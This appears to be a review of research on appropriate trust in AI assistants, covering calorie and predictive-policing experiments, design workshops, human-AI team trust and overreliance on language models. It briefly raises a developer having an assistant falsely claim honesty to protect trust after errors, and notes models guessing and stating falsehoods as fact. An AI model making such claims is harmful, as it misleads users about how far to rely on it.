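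Errors affected trust much more than the wording of the explanations did. One error after a correct answer lowered trust by about 15 points, and two in a row lowered it by about 35. The honesty explanations seem mainly to have reduced these drops. One participant in that group said the assistant talked a lot about being honest and added, "I think it is, so I trust it". If claiming to be honest is enough to protect trust after a mistake, a dishonest developer could have an assistant do it too. The honesty group also scored only 1.5 points above the baseline on appropriate trust.

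Participants' own ratings differed little between the groups. Average helpfulness ranged from 6.3 to 6.7 out of 10, and comfort with the decision was also nearly identical.

### Better choices or more trust?

The fairness explanations raised appropriate trust by 13.4 points over the baseline, but people chose the better or equal party only 2.5 points more often. About four fifths of the gain therefore corresponds to a drop in rounds where people made a good choice that contradicted the answer they had ticked. The explanations mostly made people's stated beliefs and choices more consistent.

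By the group's definition this is still an improvement, because trust is a belief, and people who acted against their stated belief and got a good outcome had believed the wrong thing, except in ties. But some of the inconsistency was reasonable. One participant thought the assistant was better at identifying a dish but chose their own answer to avoid losing points, because they remembered it had been wrong about a similar dish. Another was testing whether it would help to tick the box and then ignore the assistant, so neither answer is good evidence of confused trust.

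Beliefs can also become more accurate just because people trust more. A participant who ticked the box and chose the assistant every time would have had appropriate trust in at least 11 of 15 rounds, or 73 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the fairness group. Mehrotra and colleagues observe that the fairness explanations worked by increasing trust rather than decreasing it. They suggest that these explanations made people think harder, but they did not measure effort.

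Participants responded differently when the assistant admitted its limits. One person in the fairness group took the admission that the data were biased as a sign that the assistant was "more trustworthy than my common sense". Another, unsure about the vegetables in a salad, saw that the assistant was also unsure, went with their own answer and was right. Designers should want the second response. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely improve joint performance unless they let people check the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does. Anyone who knew the dish could do some checking with the list of ingredients. Knowing who had labelled the picture gave participants a reason for caution but didn't help them work out the calories.

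If the fairness explanations mainly raised trust, they should also have increased over-trust. Over-trust was most common in the fairness group, at 8.8 per cent of rounds against 5.0 at baseline, but the difference was not significant (p = .326). These percentages may understate the problem, because over-trust can by definition occur only when the assistant is wrong, which happened in four rounds. As a share of those rounds, over-trust was 33 per cent with fairness explanations and 19 per cent at baseline. The regression estimate is also very imprecise. It is compatible with odds of over-trust anywhere from less than half to about 19 times those at baseline, so the lack of a significant difference is not reassuring.

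The regression found no association between over-trust and the assistant's errors (a coefficient of −0.031, p = .891). The association should have been very strong, because over-trust requires the participant's guess to be closer than the assistant's, which is impossible when the assistant is exactly right. Either the variable recorded something other than an error in that round, or the researchers put some rounds in the wrong category. The article doesn't resolve this, so the other categories are also in doubt, because they depend on the same comparison of guesses.

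### Sound decisions with bad luck

Even with perfect data, the measure would sometimes misclassify good judgment. A participant who knows nothing about Burmese food, but has noticed that the assistant is right about three times in four, has good reason to rely on it for a Burmese dish. If the assistant is wrong and the participant's own guess is closer, the study records over-trust. The study also records appropriate trust when a participant ignores the assistant for no good reason and gets lucky.

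*In Search of Verifiability* criticizes this kind of scoring, which it calls outcome-graded. In its example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. The paper favors judging reliance by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better, given what the person knew at the time. Participants in the calorie study's pilot seem to have reasoned this way, trusting themselves on familiar cuisines and often turning to the assistant for others.

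The researchers could apply such a standard to their own data, because each participant guessed before seeing the assistant's answer. Those guesses would show how accurate each person was, although 15 rounds are too few to estimate anyone's skill at a particular cuisine. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. Applying this distinction to the experiment could show whether people in the fairness group chose the assistant more often or became better at recognizing when to choose it.

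### Integrity in words, trustworthiness in calories

The group's 2021 definition of trustworthiness includes integrity, but the experiment scored the assistant's trustworthiness on accuracy alone. Integrity appeared only in what the assistant said, so an assistant that falsely claimed to be honest would have received the same score as an equally accurate one whose claims were true. The study therefore tests whether expressions of integrity help people judge ability. It cannot show whether people recognize integrity, because no group's assistant had more integrity than another's.

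*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) comes closer to such a test. Participants worked with an AI whose stated confidence was too low, accurate or too high. An overconfident AI, for example, claimed 90 per cent confidence but was right 70 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers also told participants which kind of AI they had. Adding the honesty explanations to a design like this would show whether people trust a truthful assistant more than one that only claims to be honest.

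The assistants were also equally reliable in all four groups. This makes the comparison between explanations fairer, but it only partly meets Miller's criteria, because accuracy varied between rounds but not between assistants. The study would have needed another group, with an assistant that was usually wrong, to show whether the fairness explanations also lower trust when they should.

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The integrity explanations averaged 125 to 130 words and the baseline 55, so length might explain part of the difference from the baseline, but not why fairness did better than honesty and transparency. The fairness texts may also have been more technical. The transparency group also had to interpret pictures, which some participants found confusing or excessive, so its poor result may be weak evidence about transparency as a principle. Because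 the errors came in the same rounds for everyone, the researchers could not separate the effects of the errors from those of learning or fatigue.

The authors also note that few people use AI to estimate calories from photographs, and that the task forced an exclusive choice between two answers. Such a choice resembles deciding whether to switch on a car's cruise control, but in a team people can combine their judgment with the machine's. In the dissertation, Mehrotra adds that the study left out the 2021 paper's beliefs about beliefs because they were too complex to measure. The assistant therefore had no estimate of how much a participant trusted it, so it could not adapt its explanations to someone who trusted it too much. The group's later experiment on policing compared text, images and the two combined, so it did not retest the effect of the fairness explanations.

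## Policing, design practice and overreliance, 2024 to 2026

Police forces in several countries use software that predicts where crimes are likely, so they can send patrols there. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues used this setting to test whether the format of an explanation affects appropriate trust. An earlier version of the work is a chapter of Mehrotra's dissertation.

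### Choosing where to patrol

The researchers gave the same task to 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people recruited through Prolific who had no police experience. The officers were aged 65 to 70, and most had held senior posts. Serving officers were reluctant to take part during the debate over the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. All 12 retired officers knew about predictive policing, but only two had heard of or used AI in it.

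In each of eight rounds, participants had three minutes to choose a patrol location on a map. They read notes about how long they had supposedly worked in the area, where past offenders had gone and what police intelligence had reported. A simulated AI assistant then chose a location. Participants ticked a box if they thought the assistant was more accurate than they were, and could then keep their own choice, take the assistant's or mark a new location. The scoring was the same as in the calorie experiment, but participants saw their score only at the end. In the earlier experiment, visible errors had affected trust more than the explanations did. Here participants saw no errors, so they had to judge the assistant by its choices, its explanations and the notes.

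Each participant received either no explanation or one presented as text, a visual display or a hybrid of the two. The text and the display contained the same information: the assistant's confidence and uncertainties, a similar case from police records, and the weight of factors such as past crimes, the day of the week and demographics. One display included a warning that the data on recent trends were nine months old.

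The researchers fixed the correct answers in advance because nobody can prove that a patrol went to the best place. They also set the participant's trustworthiness based on the experience described in the notes, and the assistant's based on how much data it had about the location.

| Round | Participant's trustworthiness | Assistant's trustworthiness | Notes point to | Assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
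| 1 | High | High | Right place | Right place |
| 2 | Low | High | Wrong place | Right place |
| 3 | Low | Low | Wrong place | Right place |
| 4 | High | High | Right place | Wrong place |
| 5 | High | Low | Right place | Right place |
| 6 | Low | High | Wrong place | Wrong place |
| 7 | Low | Low | Right place | Wrong place |
| 8 | High | Low | Right place | Wrong place |

Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures. The first is how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, which the researchers treat as appropriate reliance. The second is the group's own measure of appropriate trust, which compares the ticked box and the final choice with who was more trustworthy. The other two are the share of rounds in which people switched to the assistant's choice and the share in which they agreed with it in the end. The researchers call these last two measures of calibrated trust,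 but someone who always switched to the assistant's choice would get the highest score on both.

The group's own measure works better here than in the calorie experiment, because trustworthiness no longer depends on who happened to be right in that round. By this measure, an inexperienced participant who relies on the well-informed assistant in round 6 trusts it appropriately, even though the assistant is wrong. Under the reliance measure, the same choice is a mistake. Among the officers, Mehrotra found no significant correlation between the two measures.

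The assistant was right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data, so even an explanation that made the quality of the data perfectly clear would not have helped anyone tell its right choices from its wrong ones. This design flaw weakens the study as a test of whether explanations improve reliance, but not as a test of the group's own measure.

### More trust, but not more appropriate trust

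No format made trust more appropriate. Among the lay users, the format had no significant effect on any of the four measures and accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. They compared the officers' counts without a statistical test and saw no major differences. On average, officers chose the right place in four of the eight rounds and lay users in three. Always following the notes would have given five correct answers, and always accepting the assistant's choice four.

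Subjective trust showed a different pattern among the officers. On a scale from −100 to 100, those with hybrid explanations reported an average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other formats. Mehrotra and colleagues later call this increase significant, but they report no test of it, and there were only 12 officers, or about three per format. The evidence that hybrid explanations raise experts' trust is therefore very weak. The 180 lay users showed no such effect (p = .479).

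Lay users did rate visual and hybrid explanations as more useful than no explanation. The paper gives an effect size of 0.2 for format, which would be large, but its test statistic, F(3, 1436) = 4.35, implies about 0.009. The 1436 degrees of freedom also mean that the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which exaggerates significance. In addition, people in the comparison group rated the usefulness of explanations they had never received.

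The comments help explain why the formats made so little difference. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's choice. *Just Like I Thought*, an earlier experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive judgment, and that explanations had no effect on trust. Officers who use advice this way avoid some of the AI's errors, but they can't benefit from it when they are wrong and it is right.

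Twelve lay users reported the opposite habit. When an explanation was hard to follow, they said, they accepted the assistant's answer because working out whether it was right took too much effort. For them, a confusing explanation led to more reliance, whatever they believed about the assistant.

The paper's title comes from an officer's comment that explanations would not help anyone trust a "fundamentally biased system". The group's 2021 definition includes integrity in trustworthiness, so this judgment could be appropriate. But the experiment defined the assistant's trustworthiness by its data, so an officer who rejected the assistant on principle could count as under-trusting it. Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out the ethics of predictive policing and the people it affects. They cite work by Ensign and colleagues on feedback loops, in which predictions keep sending police to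 the same neighbourhoods regardless of the crime rate. An explanation that lists demographics as a major factor might give an officer good reason to trust such a system less.

### Two alternatives to explaining a recommendation

In their 2024 review, Mehrotra and colleagues had already discussed two frameworks whose proponents doubt that explanations are the right remedy. One is Tim Miller's evaluative AI. Miller argues that a recommendation with an explanation takes control away from the person making a high-stakes decision and makes them less likely to think critically. He wants systems to help people explore the options instead of defending one. A policing system of this kind might show the evidence for and against each place on the map and leave the choice to the officer.

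Mehrotra suggests that showing people evidence without a recommendation could help calibrate trust, because it fits how they reach decisions and leaves them no recommendation to follow blindly. The policing studies make the idea more attractive but don't test it, because every participant received a recommendation. It may not help the twelve lay users who gave up on checking one explanation, since they would have to weigh evidence about several places. People can also over-trust evidence. If past patrols have distorted the crime records, a balanced display of those records will still mislead. Testing the idea would also require new measures, because measures of whether people agree with or switch to a recommendation wouldn't apply.

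Contestable AI, a framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, shifts attention from the user to the person the system makes a decision about. A resident whose street gets extra patrols gains little from knowing how much weight the system gave to the day of the week. As Mehrotra and colleagues describe the framework, trust that comes from explanations is inappropriate unless people can use those explanations to challenge the decision.

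The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the group's definition, since a resident with no way to appeal could still have an accurate belief about how well the system predicts crime. The two positions are closer if trustworthiness includes integrity, because the lack of any appeal is then a reason to consider the whole arrangement less trustworthy. That would lower the appropriate level of trust without making every belief about the system wrong.

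In a cautious reply, Mehrotra and colleagues point to a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which experts adopted parts of an AI's recommendations and used the explanations to gain confidence in their own decisions. They conclude that the value of explanations remains an open question, and that designers who use them must make them useful to the intended audience. They mention Astrid Bertrand's suggestions to make explanations interactive, phrase them as questions, present them in several media and adapt their complexity. The hybrid format in the policing studies was a simple version of presenting explanations in several media, and it did not make trust more appropriate.

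This reply is about users, so it leaves the contestability objection largely unanswered. The same is true of the 2025 paper's recommendations. Mehrotra and colleagues want public bodies to judge AI systems by the quality of decisions rather than by subjective trust, to take users' expertise into account and to let officers overrule the system. Letting officers overrule it may protect residents from some bad predictions, but it gives residents no power to challenge predictions themselves.

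### How designers understand appropriate trust

People who build AI systems may not think about trust in the terms researchers use. For *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (2024), Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues held three workshops in December 2023 with 13 master's and doctoral students working on AI projects. Five had a technical background and eight had trained in industrial design. The students planned a system that would recommend long-term diabetes plans and answer questions from patients and doctors at a medical practice in Delft. They mapped everyone with a stake in the system, then drew up a design process from first idea to maintenance.

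Degachi and colleagues found that participants understood appropriate trust in three ways. One was ethical development, which meant collecting only necessary data, protecting privacy and giving patients a say in the system's purpose. One group discussed a system that would alert the doctor if a patient stopped taking insulin, perhaps without showing the doctor the underlying data. Participants also worried that insurers and food companies would have more influence over the design than patients would.

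Another approach was to communicate trustworthiness, for example by stating the system's limits and letting patients trace where their data go. One participant's ideal was a patient who is "able to assess when to believe and when not to believe". The last was interactivity, which meant letting users control what they share and see, and giving them ways to report mistakes. One participant wanted a slider for the amount of information.

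These ideas go beyond accuracy, as the group had hoped researchers would. But participants often focused on increasing trust rather than making it appropriate. Degachi and colleagues report that participants wanted ethical development to remove causes of under-trust and create opportunities to foster trust, and that they wanted interactivity mostly to foster trust too. Over-trust came up mainly in discussions of communication, where one participant suggested making clear that the system "doesn't know everything yet". A slider and a feedback form could make patients feel in control of a system that gives poor advice, so a designer would still need to check whether patients trust it too much.

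The workshops show how a few students reasoned about an imaginary product, and nobody built or tested their designs. Degachi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the single medical case and the influence of participants' own culture. Commercial developers may also face pressures that students do not. In the group's review, Mehrotra and colleagues cite research by Griffin and colleagues in which developers underestimated their power over ethical choices. Mehrotra and colleagues infer that guidelines and toolkits may not be enough unless they account for the industry's culture.

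### From pairs to teams

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of three workshops held in 2023 and 2024. It is a research agenda and reports no experiment. Tielman wrote the section on research challenges with contributions from Anna-Sophie Ulfert, an organizational psychologist, so that section is better evidence of Tielman's own views than the papers led by Mehrotra.

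The paper keeps the idea that trust is a belief about trustworthiness, but changes the 2021 account of mutual trust. It calls an agent's trust in a person "artificial trust", an internal model of how far the agent can rely on that person. This model need not work like human trust, and can be quite mundane. For example, a robot that needs help should turn to a colleague who is nearby and idle rather than one who is busy and far away. The 2021 account applied the same standard to trust in both directions. Tielman and colleagues still want artificial trust to be appropriate, but suggest that in morally sensitive situations it may be better for an agent to err towards trusting the human too much and itself too little.

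Tielman and colleagues are also more doubtful that anyone can measure the match between trust and trustworthiness. Researchers can test an AI system's accuracy, but they have no direct measure of how trustworthy a human teammate is. Tielman and colleagues therefore suggest judging artificial trust, an agent's trust in a human, by its results, such as whether the agent assigns tasks well. This is practical, but a team can succeed even when its members misjudge each other, so success would not prove that the trust was appropriate. For human trust in an agent, they again point to the lack of a common scale and leave the problem open.

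Most research on changing trust has tried to increase it. Tielman and colleagues want more work on "trust dampening", deliberately lowering trust that is too high. An agent would first have to detect over-trust, and a person's reliance is an unreliable sign of it. Tielman and colleagues also ask whether calibrating trust is always worth the time and mental effort. A team in a hurry might do better with roughly accurate trust than with a long process of improving it. The group's earlier work treated calibrated trust as the goal, but here they treat it as one goal among several.

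Organizational psychology defines team trust as members' shared belief that they can rely on each other. In larger teams that include machines, it is unclear whether a person's belief and an agent's internal variable can form a shared belief. A worker's trust in a new AI teammate may also depend on their trust in the manager who introduced it, which extends the earlier question about trust in developers.

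Parts of the policing studies conflict with the advice on methods. Tielman and colleagues warn against defining trust as an attitude and then measuring it by behaviour, and they treat agreement and switching rates as measures of reliance. The 2025 paper defines trust as a belief but uses both rates to measure calibrated trust. Tielman and colleagues also recommend longer interactions and more realistic tasks, because people need experience with a system to calibrate their trust in it. The participants got very little of that experience in eight rounds without feedback.

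### Overreliance on language models

The AI assistants in the Delft group's calorie and policing experiments did one narrow task and gave explanations the researchers had prepared. Many people now use language models, which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Applying the group's ideas to these models is reasonable, but the evidence comes from other researchers.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which the researchers inserted plausible false information into a language model's answers. Participants solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip within a time limit. They worked on one half of the screen and had the language model and a search engine on the other, so they could check the model's answers. The researchers defined overreliance as the extent to which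 the false information appeared in or influenced the final work.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) studied 77 participants, according to its summary. Those who over-relied least took care to understand the task and went through the material in detail. Those who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the initial reading and keep returning to the model. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

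That hesitation suggests that some people relied on the model more than they trusted it, which matters for the group's theory. As with the lay users in the policing study who found checking too much work, a more accurate belief about the system might not have changed their behaviour. Cognitive forcing may suit them better than further explanation. However, the behavioural patterns don't prove what causes overreliance. Copying a paragraph that contains a planted error puts the error into the person's work, so copying is partly what the study measured. The measure also leaves out the opposite mistake of using the model too little.

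Even a careful user would find it hard to know how much trust a current model deserves. A model that lacks a fact may guess instead of saying so, and a wrong guess can look just like a correct answer. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports benchmark results in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, or state something false as fact. On a different measure, factual knowledge, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

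A user cannot tell from a model's high knowledge score how often it guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, but one guesses wrongly on 20 of the remaining 40 and the other on only 2. Then 75 per cent of the first model's 80 answers are right, compared with 97 per cent of the second model's 62. Someone who got used to the second model and then switched to the first would over-trust its answers if they kept the same level of trust.
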